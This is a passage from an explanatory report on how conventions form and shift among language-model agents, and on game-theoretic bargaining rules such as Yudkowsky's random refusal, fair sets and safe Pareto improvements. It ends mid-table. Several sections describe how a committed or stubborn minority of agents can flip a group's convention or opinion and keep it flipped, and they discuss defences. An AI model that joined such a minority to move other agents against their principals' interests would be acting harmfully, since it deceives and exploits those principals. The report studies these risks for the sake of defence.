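All names are worth the same, as in Pure Coordination, and agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group.

A small calculation shows how a minority can change a group's convention. Suppose that in a large group, every flexible agent remembers the names its last three partners chose and picks the most common one. This is a simple form of fictitious play, in which an agent chooses the best response to its partners' recent behaviour. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that fictitious play describes the choices of language-model agents in the naming game well.

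At first everyone uses the old name. Then a share c of the agents commits to a new name for good. Let q be the chance that a random partner uses the new name. At least two of an agent's last three partners used it with probability 3q² − 2q³, so after everyone has had three more meetings, the chance becomes

q′ = c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³).

If 10 per cent of agents are committed, q starts at 10 per cent. About 3 per cent of the flexible agents meet committed agents in at least two of their three meetings and switch, which raises q to 12.5 per cent. These converts win over a few others, but many of them soon switch back, and q never gets past one sixth. If 15 per cent are committed, 6 per cent of the flexible agents switch in the first step. By the tenth step 57 per cent have switched, and by the fourteenth nearly all have. The critical mass, meaning the smallest committed share that converts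 everyone, is one ninth.

The critical mass depends on how much the agents remember:

| Meetings remembered | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 | any committed agent is enough |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |

### Conventions among copies of a language model

Ashery and colleagues tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most groups, 24 copies of one model each remembered five meetings and chose one of ten letters as a name. The instructions didn't mention a group, so an agent had no reason to think about anyone but its next partner. Each model's groups still settled on a single letter, and three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

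Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In one test, agents could choose only Q or M. Llama-3.1-70B agents with an empty memory chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents also had no initial preference, and 26 of their 40 groups settled on M.

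The preference appeared once the agents had a history of earlier rounds. A Llama-3.1 agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing a single agent without a history would not reveal this bias.

### How large the minority has to be

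Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that already agreed on one of the two names and added committed agents, which always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch a group to the other name.

| Model | Group size | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
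| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q without outside pressure, while the Llama-2 groups kept M until a two-thirds majority of agents was committed to Q, so a single threshold for all language models would mean little.

The differences between models are also uncertain. Each figure comes from ten runs, or three for Llama-3-70B. For the other models, the committed agents had only 30 rounds to convert the group, so fewer of them might have been enough with more time. The Llama-3-70B agents remembered three meetings instead of five, which may partly explain why so few committed agents could convert them.

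People resist a committed minority about as well as the Claude agents did. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs earned money if they both gave the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on another.

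In the five groups where confederates made up 21 per cent or less, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the others adopted it. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name spread to most participants only in the group with the extra one. In Centola and colleagues' own model, with a memory of 12 meetings, the critical mass for large groups was 24.3 per cent. They don't expect a 25 per cent threshold to apply everywhere.

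Theoretical work has produced much lower thresholds. In the classic naming game, each agent keeps a list of names, and a speaker picks one from its list. If the listener knows the name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it. According to Baronchelli's *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), about 10 per cent of agents can overturn a convention in this game, or between 10 and 40 per cent if agents differ in commitment. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) gives a threshold of about 7 per cent when only the listener updates its list. These thresholds are probably lower than the human one because an agent in the classic game forgets the old name after one successful use of the new one.

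In a big group, a minority just below the critical mass takes much longer to change the convention than one just above it. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) show in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* that the time to a takeover grows logarithmically with the group's size when the minority is above the critical mass, but exponentially when it is below.

Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) report the most extreme result in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*. They simulated the game on records of who met whom in a French high school, including meetings of up to five people. In 95 per cent of runs, one committed agent converted the whole group of 327. This required the other agents to be somewhat reluctant to give up old names, which matters for the defences discussed below.

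### Larger groups and networks

Running thousands of language-model agents is expensive. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) avoided this cost by recording how likely a model was to choose each name after every possible history of up to five meetings. These probabilities let them simulate large groups. They used four models and eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "her" and "his".

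Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time, groups of 100 did 98 per cent of the time, and groups of 1,000 always did. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also reverse the preference of individual agents. Single Llama-3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

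Flint and colleagues call such results collective misalignment, meaning a gap between what individuals and groups prefer, not a conflict with human values. Another finding may matter more to companies that use different models. Groups of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 agents settled on "his", while groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B agents settled on "her", although the individual agents had nearly identical tendencies. Each group would work well internally but clash with the other, like the programs for Cat and Dog, though Flint and colleagues didn't test mixed groups.

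In all these language-model experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where each agent meets only its contacts (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*). On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median critical mass was 16 per cent when committed agents were placed at random, 3 per cent when they held the best-connected positions, and 35 per cent when they held the least connected ones.

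For most models, random takeovers were also easier in a network. Replacing the name that Phi-4 agents favoured required a committed minority of 29 per cent when everyone could meet, but 13 per cent when each agent had four contacts. For Llama-3.1, the required share instead rose from 24 to 31 per cent.

### Conformity without rewards

The naming game rewards agents for matching each other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed this incentive. They showed one agent after another a list of all the other agents' opinions and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. They tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The agents had no memory, and most answered with little or no reasoning.

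Let m be the balance of opinion, which is 1 if all the others support the first opinion and −1 if all support the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2, a mild preference for the first opinion. Facing an even split, the agent chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the others hold the second, it chooses the first only 6 per cent of the time. A large group that starts out supporting the second opinion therefore stays there, with about 94 per cent in favour, although every member leans the other way.

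A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the preference is weak enough. For β = 2, the preference must be below about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met both conditions for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent did for GPT-5 mini.

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether outsiders could push a group into this state by adding stubborn agents to 50 Gemma agents and later removing them. Left alone, the Gemma agents favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification. Adding 35 stubborn agents with the opposite view reversed this preference, and the group kept its new position after they were removed. On renewable energy, where Gemma's preference was stronger, the group returned to its original view even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents. The researchers report that fewer than 10 per cent can be enough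 for some pairs, but the 35 stubborn agents in the gender test were a large minority, about 41 per cent of the 85 agents.

A convention changed by an adversary can therefore stay changed after the adversary leaves. This also happens in the naming game once every agent's memory contains only the new name.

### When a takeover would do harm

A committed minority that changes a convention is not exploiting the group in the sense used earlier, where a counterpart gains at an agent's expense. In the naming game a match earns 100 points whatever the name, so after a complete takeover everyone, including the committed agents, scores as before. The only losses come during the change, and they fall mainly on the committed agents. Suppose 6 agents in a group of 24 are committed and no flexible agent has switched yet. A committed agent can match only 5 of its 23 possible partners, so it averages −17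 points per meeting, while a flexible agent averages 61.

For a takeover to be profitable, the conventions must benefit the two sides differently. Suppose sellers' agents play as Agent 1 in the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, and buyers' agents as Agent 2. B gives a seller a payoff of 4 and a buyer 1, while S gives each 2. Everyone starts with S, then some sellers commit to B. Each flexible agent remembers its last five partners and makes the move that would have scored highest against them.

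A buyer then gives up S only if at least four of its last five sellers played B, while a flexible seller does so if at least two of its last five buyers played B. When the earlier calculation is repeated with these rules, a committed 35 per cent of sellers is too few to change the convention, but 40 per cent converts everyone. If there are as many buyers as sellers, 40 per cent of sellers is a fifth of all agents. After the change, each buyer gets 1 per deal instead of 2, and each seller gets 4, including the sellers that never committed. The committed sellers earn almost nothing at first, so the plan is worthwhile for them only if they expect to keep trading for long enough afterwards.

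A convention can also suit all the agents but harm someone else. If sellers' agents come to expect high prices from one another, customers pay more. Passaro and colleagues mention pricing by autonomous agents as one area where such conventions could matter.

None of these experiments measured a loss of this kind. Ashery and colleagues leave unequal payoffs to future work. De Marzo and colleagues come closest, because their stubborn agents moved groups away from a position the models preferred. But no principal lost anything when an agent changed its opinion. The experiments are good evidence that a minority can move a group of adaptive agents. It is less certain that a minority could move them against their principals' interests, since agents that see their scores fall might resist, as the buyers in the example do for a while.

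### Slower updating and its costs

The obvious defence is to make agents slower to change. In the earlier table, extending the memory from three meetings to 11 raises the critical mass from 11 to 24 per cent. But a longer memory also makes an agent slower to adapt when it joins an honest group that uses another name. With a memory of three, it fails twice before it switches, and with a memory of 11 it fails six times. Each failure scores 150 points less than a match, so the agent with the longer memory loses 900 points instead of 300.

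This defence also has a limit. In Centola and colleagues' model, the critical mass stays well below half of the group even when agents remember more than 100 meetings. Giving agents a bias towards the established convention raises the critical mass only slightly.

Slower updating also affects how groups first reach agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran the naming game with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three contacts. A longer memory delayed agreement in networks with short paths between agents, while in tightly clustered networks it made agents settle sooner, but on several competing names. A company that gave its agents longer memories to protect a convention could therefore end up with several.

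Some kinds of reluctance to change help the minority. Iacopini and colleagues varied the probability that a group drops its other names after agreeing on one. With 3 per cent of agents committed, the old name survived when this probability was high, the minority converted everyone when it was 41 per cent, and both names stayed in use when it was 28 per cent. An agent that won't delete the old name still learns the new one and repeats it to others, so the new name spreads before anyone has abandoned the old. Agents with a long memory, by contrast, don't use the new name until most of their recent partners have.

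Slowing a committed minority may only delay its takeover. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) models committed agents that move around a network while the other agents copy the majority of what they have recently seen nearby. In most settings, the committed agents converted everyone if they had enough time. The delay is still useful if someone is monitoring the group and can remove the committed agents.

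Controlling which agents meet may have fewer drawbacks. For most of the models Passaro and colleagues studied, groups in which everyone could meet agreed faster and were harder to take over. Where some agents need many more contacts than others, an operator could reserve the well-connected positions for agents it trusts. It could also have agents count each partner once, however often that partner speaks. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a small minority that posts more than everyone else can have as much influence as a large one.

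## Accepting unfair terms without rewarding unfair claims

When a partner insists on a norm that favours it, an agent can, instead of giving way or refusing, accept a deal it considers unfair, provided the partner gets less than it would from a fair deal. Both agents still gain from dealing with each other, but the partner gains nothing by insisting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed this in 2013, and *Cooperative Oracles* later put the idea in mathematical form.

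### Deals that cost both sides something

Suppose two agents can divide 24 units between them, and each gets 8 if they fail to agree. Agent 1 thinks equal shares are fair, and Agent 2 thinks it should get slightly more. The payoffs below are Yudkowsky's.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair according to Agent 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Fair according to Agent 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Compromise | 10 | 11 |
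| No deal | 8 | 8 |

If Agent 1 accepts 11 and lets Agent 2 have 13, Agent 2 gains a unit by making its claim, and other agents have a reason to develop similar views. If Agent 1 accepts only equal shares and Agent 2 insists on its own terms, both get 8. Yudkowsky's rule allows Agent 1 to accept the compromise, because Agent 2 then gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have got by agreeing to equal shares. Agent 2 can accept it for the same reason, since Agent 1 gets 10 instead of the 11 that Agent 2 thought it deserved. Under the compromise, the agents together gain only 5 of the 8 units they could have gained by dealing with each other.

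To find such a compromise, each agent prepares a list of deals that starts with the one it considers fair and gets worse for both sides. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* quotes a version that begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so the other side loses one unit for every two that the agent gives up. At that rate, Agent 1's list runs from (12, 12) through (11, 11.5) to (10, 11), and Agent 2's runs from (11, 13) through (10.5, 12) to (10, 11). The lists meet at (10, 11), the compromise in the table. Yudkowsky suggests ending each list well before it reaches the no-deal outcome, so that an agent with an extreme view of fairness gets no deal.

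### Armstrong's alternative

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied that each agent could get what the other thinks it deserves. Agent 2 thinks Agent 1 deserves 11, and Agent 1 thinks Agent 2 deserves 12, so the result is (11, 12). This is better for both than (10, 11) and wastes only one unit. In the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, where B gives (4, 1) and S gives (2, 2), a utilitarian Agent 1 and an egalitarian Agent 2 would get (2, 1) under Armstrong's rule. These are the same payoffs as in the rotation described earlier, which wastes a third of the rounds.

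However, an agent's claim no longer affects its own payoff. Agent 2 gets 12 whether it claims 13 or 16, but a claim of 16 leaves Agent 1 with only 8. If Agent 2 had even a slight wish to harm Agent 1, it would claim 16. Even if it were purely selfish, it could threaten to claim 16 unless Agent 1 agreed that Agent 2 deserved more, since carrying out the threat would not lower its own payoff.

Yudkowsky pointed out a further problem. If an agent loses nothing by exaggerating to everyone else, a single partner that accepts whatever it claims makes exaggerating worthwhile. Let k be the amount the other side loses for each unit an agent gives up on its list. Armstrong's rule corresponds to k = 0, and the lists above use k = 0.5. In this example, each agent ends up with 1/(1 − k) less than it thinks it deserves. If Agent 2 privately accepts equal shares but claims 13, it loses k/(1 − k) with partners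 that follow the rule and gains 1 with partners that accept any claim. Exaggerating is therefore worthwhile if the share of partners that accept any claim is greater than k.

| k | Result when both are sincere | Units wasted | Share of accepting partners above which exaggeration pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11, 12 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10.9, 11.9 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10, 11 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 8.7, 9.7 | 5.7 | 70% |

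A small penalty wastes little, and it is enough if nearly every agent follows the rule. If many agents give way, sincere agents have to waste much more to deter dishonest claims.

### Refusing at random

When a deal has no obvious wasteful version, an agent can create one by sometimes refusing. Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share of 10 units, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder thinks 5 is fair. If the proposer offers 4, keeping 6 for itself, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. On average, the proposer then gets slightly less than the 5 it would get from a fair offer, and the responder gets about 3.33.

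| Offer | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer expects (just under) | Responder expects (about) | Expected waste (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always accepts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

*Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky adds that the responder should accept slightly less often than these probabilities, with a larger reduction for lower offers, so that a greedier proposer always expects to get less. He writes that the aim "is not to punish a greedy opponent" but to limit the losses when people honestly disagree.

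Those losses are still considerable. If the proposer sincerely thinks that 6 for itself and 4 for the responder is fair, one deal in six fails. The responder then gets 3.33 on average, which is less than it would get under either side's standard. If it knew that the proposer was sincere and would make the same offer whatever the responder's policy, it would do better to accept the 4. But it usually can't know this, as the discussion of pretended norms showed.

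The policy does better than rigidity in the asymmetric game. If Agent 2 always plays S, Agent 1 can play S at random in just under half the rounds and B in the rest. Agent 2 then averages just under 1, so insisting on S gains it nothing over matching on B. Agent 1 also averages just under 1, instead of the 0 it would get by being rigid. With the earlier mix of partners, in which a share s are rigid and the rest respond to Agent 1's policy, Agent 1 averages about 4(1 − s) + s = 4 − 3s. This is more than a rigid agent gets if any partners are rigid, and more than the 2 that a fully flexible agent gets if fewer than two thirds are.

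*Probabilistic Negotiation* includes the objection that random refusal can't get a higher offer out of a calculating proposer than a fixed minimum of 5 would. This is true, and random refusal has an advantage only when the proposer would offer less than 5 anyway. Another part of the objection is that an overoptimistic proposer may make a low offer and hope it is accepted. Such a proposer loses a little on average, but the responder loses more.

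When failure would be very harmful, rare refusals are enough to discourage unfair claims. If a refusal left both sides at −100 instead of 0, the responder could accept an offer of 4 about 99 per cent of the time, and the proposer would still expect no more than 5, while the responder would expect about 3. These averages are a good guide for an agent that repeats the deal thousands of times. But two parties that negotiate only once, over something like a war, would be accepting a 1 per cent chance of disaster to discourage a claim that might be sincere.

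### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* extends Yudkowsky's idea to any number of agents. Each agent has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The set may include outcomes in which the agent exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every agent's fair set.

This only works if the fair sets have an outcome in common. To ensure that they do, *Cooperative Oracles* requires each fair set to come from a rule fᵢ. The rule takes the policies of all the agents, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and returns a set of acceptable policies for agent i. An outcome is in agent i's fair set exactly when aᵢ is in fᵢ(a). The rule must

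- always return at least one policy;
- return every mixture of any two policies it returns;
- have a closed graph, which rules out certain sudden jumps in what is acceptable when the other agents' policies change slightly.

Whatever the others do, an agent can therefore reply in a way that does not leave it exploited by its own standards. In the asymmetric game, a utilitarian Agent 1 could reply to S by playing S at most half the time.

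The proof combines the agents' rules into one rule that returns policies acceptable to everybody. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, guarantees that some outcome a is among those the combined rule returns when given a. That outcome is in every fair set. The outcomes common to all the fair sets form a closed and bounded set, so at least one is best for Agent 1. From the outcomes best for Agent 1, the proof picks those best for Agent 2, and so on. No other common outcome can improve on the final choice for one agent without making another worse off.

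An example shows how much two demanding agents can still gain. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, let p₁ and p₂ be the agents' probabilities of cooperating, with payoffs u₁ = 2p₂ − p₁ and u₂ = 2p₁ − p₂. Full cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. Each agent thinks that it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. Agent 1's fair set therefore contains the outcomes with

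u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁),

and Agent 2's is the mirror image. The best common outcome gives both the same payoff u, where u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), so u is about 0.77. The agents keep more than three quarters of the gains from cooperation, although each began by claiming more than an equal share.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose each agent is willing to cooperate at most half as often as the other. These fair sets satisfy all the conditions, but the only outcome they share is mutual defection.

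Fair sets can also fail to single out one outcome. In another example from *Cooperative Oracles*, Agent 2 considers any outcome fair if it cooperates, and Agent 1 only objects to getting less than Agent 2. The outcomes both consider fair range from (1, 1) to (2, −1). All are Pareto-optimal, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily. The procedure also takes the fair sets as given, so the theorem does not rule out that an agent could gain by reporting a false one.

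### What an agent has to know

Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that each agent already has a standard of fairness, and random refusal works the same way whether that standard is good or bad. A responder that thinks it deserves 7 of the 10 units would accept an equal split only three times in five. If the proposer also thinks it deserves 7, it offers 3, the responder accepts with probability 3/7, and 57 per cent of deals fail. Disagreements like this may be common, since the experiments by Babcock and colleagues suggest that people's honest views of fairness tend to favour their own side. Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody has derived the responder's rule from first principles.

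Calculating the acceptance probability from what the proposer deserves and what it claims doesn't require comparing the two agents' payoffs. The probability of 5/6 is the ratio of two of the proposer's own payoffs, the 5 it deserves and the 6 it claims, so it doesn't depend on the units. But the judgement that the proposer deserves 5 may depend on the units, as it does under the egalitarian rule.

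The responder does need to know what the proposer will do if the deal fails. Suppose the proposer could make 3 units by dealing with someone else. If it offers 4, it now expects 6 × 5/6 + 3 × 1/6 = 5.5, so accepting five times in six no longer discourages the offer. The alternative also changes what is fair, because the deal now creates a gain of only 7 units, and an equal division of that gain gives the proposer 6.5 and the responder 3.5. An offer of 4 is then generous, but a responder that doesn't know about the alternative will refuse it one time in six. A proposer therefore has a reason to claim a good alternative even when it has none. If the responder knows nothing about the proposer's payoffs, the only policy certain to make low offers unprofitable is to refuse them all, which makes the responder rigid again.

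The refusals also have to be credible. Once an offer of 4 arrives, the responder would do better to accept it, so its company has to fix the policy in advance and let the proposer see it. If the responder draws its random numbers in private, it can always accept and say the draw came out that way. Even an honest responder would accept ten such offers in a row about 16 per cent of the time, so a proposer would take a while to detect a dishonest one.

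Even a visible and credible policy may not influence the proposer. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that the proposer may ignore the responder's policy for the same reason that the responder ignores the proposer's demands. If many agents give way to firm demands, a proposer can benefit from making one without first looking at the responder's policy. Two agents that both reason this way are again playing Chicken.

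An agent may also decline to take part in a procedure like Yudkowsky's. In the division of 24 units, the lists give Agent 2 a payoff of 11. Suppose Agent 2 believes that without the lists, Agent 1 would accept the claim of 13 with probability c, and that otherwise both would get 8. Agent 2 then prefers to do without the lists if 13c + 8(1 − c) > 11, that is, if c is above 60 per cent. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that agreeing to such a procedure makes failure less harmful to both sides, so Agent 2 may fear that Agent 1 will respond by demanding more. Agent 1 could promise not to, but Agent 2 would have to verify what Agent 1 would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

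### Refusals and threats

A responder that turns down 4 units is not making a threat under Yudkowsky's test, although it harms both sides in order to influence what proposers do. The test compares the outcome with what would have happened if the two sides had never heard of each other, and a refused offer leaves both with what they would have had in that case. A responder would be making a threat if it promised to damage the proposer's other business unless it received 5 units, and had no reason to do the damage except to influence the proposer.

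The test's result is less comfortable when there is no neutral way to walk away. In Torges's example of two parties dividing a territory, rejecting an offer leads to war, which leaves both worse off than if they had never met. A party that rejects some offers at random is therefore threatening war with some probability, even if it only wants an equal share.

The test also doesn't rule out greed. A responder could demand 9 of the 10 units and accept an equal split only one time in five. By Yudkowsky's test, this is no more a threat than refusing an offer of 4, but most people would call it extortion. The two policies differ in the standard of fairness behind them. Impartiality rules out the demand for 9 if the two sides are in the same position. Yudkowsky says that the concept of a threat isn't yet theoretically solid.

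### Making failure less costly

Refusals waste value, some of which the agents might be able to recover afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every party at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. The parties can agree to such a change without agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

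In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. By default, the commissions send armies, and war follows if both make the demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the countries instead tell their commissions to send only their leaders, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war.

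| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices, but a clash is now harmless. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes the demand a quarter of the time, so both make it one time in 16. Previously that would have led to war, and avoiding war raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

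The commissions must use the false payoff for a clash, because with the real payoffs each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did. A country whose rival would have held back would then get 1 instead of 2, so the change would no longer be safe for it. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other gives matching ones. Otherwise, a country could send its army against a rival that had no army.

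The commissions' situation is convenient because a clash can be turned into an outcome as good as any other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study when such changes exist. In their approach, the agents first commit to a real action for each result of a substitute game, then play that game, whose moves have no effect in themselves. Each agent's payoffs in the substitute game must equal its original payoffs multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so that the agent has no reason to play differently than in the original game.

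This isn't possible in the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky. The outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2) are both Pareto-optimal, so a safe change must leave their payoffs unchanged. These two fixed points determine each agent's multiplier and constant, so no other payoff can change either, and a mismatch must still give (0, 0). Sauerberg and Oesterheld's results imply that letting the agents destroy some of their own payoff, which helps in certain games, doesn't help here.

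Payments between the agents help Agent 1 but not Agent 2. If the agents play B when the substitute game results in S, and Agent 1 pays Agent 2 1 unit, the payoffs are (3, 2) instead of (2, 2). With similar commitments, a mismatch can pay (2, 0). Each of Agent 1's payoffs is then half its original value plus 2, and Agent 2's are unchanged. Agent 2 can't gain from any change of this kind, because its payoff of 1 from B has to stay fixed while its payoffs above and below that can't fall. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger.

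### Renegotiating after a failure

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, take a different route, in which agents keep their demands but replace a failure with something better. Each company submits a program that can read the other's code. The programs then proceed as follows:

1. Each program has a default policy, such as always playing B, and a list of outcomes it would accept instead of a failure. The list can depend on the other program.
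2. The programs work out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome can be improved for both and the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap.
4. If the lists don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

The agents use lists because, if each named a single replacement, they might name different ones and face the original problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee each agent at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the asymmetric game this is 2 for Agent 1 and 1 for Agent 2, the same payoffs as under Armstrong's rule. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note the connection with Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's proposals and add that Yudkowsky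 did not prove that each side would choose to take part.

The value of the guarantee depends on how bad failure is. When two agents divide 10 units and a refusal leaves both with 0, each agent's worst Pareto-optimal outcome is also 0, so the guarantee recovers nothing. If a refusal instead leaves each agent with −100, the guarantee replaces −100 with 0. Renegotiation of this kind is therefore most useful for avoiding disasters, such as a war that would be worse for each side than conceding everything in dispute, and does little when failure only means an ordinary lost sale.

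The proof assumes that the companies commit independently, that each program can read the other reliably, and that both sides know all the payoffs. It also assumes that neither side expects its own willingness to renegotiate to make its partner bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this last assumption by pointing out that the fallback never gives a partner more than it could have had by conceding. In the asymmetric game, Agent 2 gets 1 whether it ends up with the fallback or goes along with B, so it gains nothing by causing a failure.

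### When a fallback leads to harder bargaining

Gaining nothing by causing a failure is not the same as having a reason to avoid one. The earlier game in which each company chooses a rigid or a flexible agent shows the difference. With the fallback, two rigid agents get (2, 1) instead of (0, 0):

| | Agent 2 rigid | Agent 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 rigid** | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Agent 1 flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

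With the fallback, a company loses nothing by choosing a rigid agent when the other agent is rigid, and gains when the other is flexible. If both companies therefore choose rigid agents, they get (2, 1). Without the fallback, the equilibrium in which each chose a rigid agent a third of the time gave them about (2.67, 1.33). The fallback would have raised this to about (2.89, 1.44) if the companies had kept choosing as before, but because they change their choices, it leaves both worse off.

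The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, treats this as a central problem in its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The group also reports there a flaw in the algorithm by DiGiovanni and colleagues. Because the algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally, a partner has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. A likely fix is to offer the fallback only to partners that do not bargain harder because of it, but the group says the details still need checking.

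The agenda describes two conditions that could keep demands from rising. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same as it would have if its partner had refused to take part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands the same as it would have if it had known in advance that the partner would refuse. An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60 per cent of the gains from every partner because it expects most of them to offer a fallback. If it had known that a particular partner wouldn't offer one, it would have demanded only 50 per cent from that partner.

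The two rigid agents in the table are in this position. Their companies choose at the same time, so neither choice depends on whether the other side offers a fallback, and participation independence holds. But both companies chose rigid agents because they expected a fallback, so foreknowledge independence fails. The agenda leaves open whether partners would insist on foreknowledge independence. In this game, whether the fallback helps or harms the companies depends on that condition.

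Checking either condition is difficult, because a partner would have to establish what an agent would have demanded in different circumstances. One suggestion in the agenda is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its real goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten the harmless thing instead. A partner could then inspect the agent's goals rather than reconstruct its reasoning. The order of decisions matters, because an agent that already has the surrogate goal when it chooses its demands treats threats against that goal as real losses, and so has no reason to demand more. If its company fixes the demands first, the company can demand too much, knowing that any threat will target something it doesn't care about.

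## Agreeing on the rule when the parties favour different rules

The methods in the last section limit the losses from a disagreement about fairness but do not resolve it. Meta-bargaining is meant to resolve it. Each party names the rule of division it favours, and a procedure fixed in advance turns the two rules into one outcome. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit the idea to van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*.

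### Van Damme's procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Each party applies its own rule to the bargaining problem and demands the payoff that the rule gives it.
2. If both parties can have what they demand, they get it.
3. If not, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a party more than it demanded.
4. Both parties apply their rules to the outcomes that remain, and the process repeats.

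Suppose two agents can divide up to 10 units, and both get 0 if they make no deal. Agent 1 could get all 10, but Agent 2 could get at most 5 because its company can't use more. The Nash rule, which maximises the product of the gains, selects (5, 5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the rule selects (6.67, 3.33).

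Agent 1's company names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Agent 2's company names the Nash rule. Agent 1 therefore demands 6.67 and Agent 2 demands 5. Together they demand more than the 10 units available. The procedure removes all outcomes that give Agent 1 more than 6.67, and the companies apply their rules again.

| Round | Most that Agent 1 can get | Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | Nash rule |
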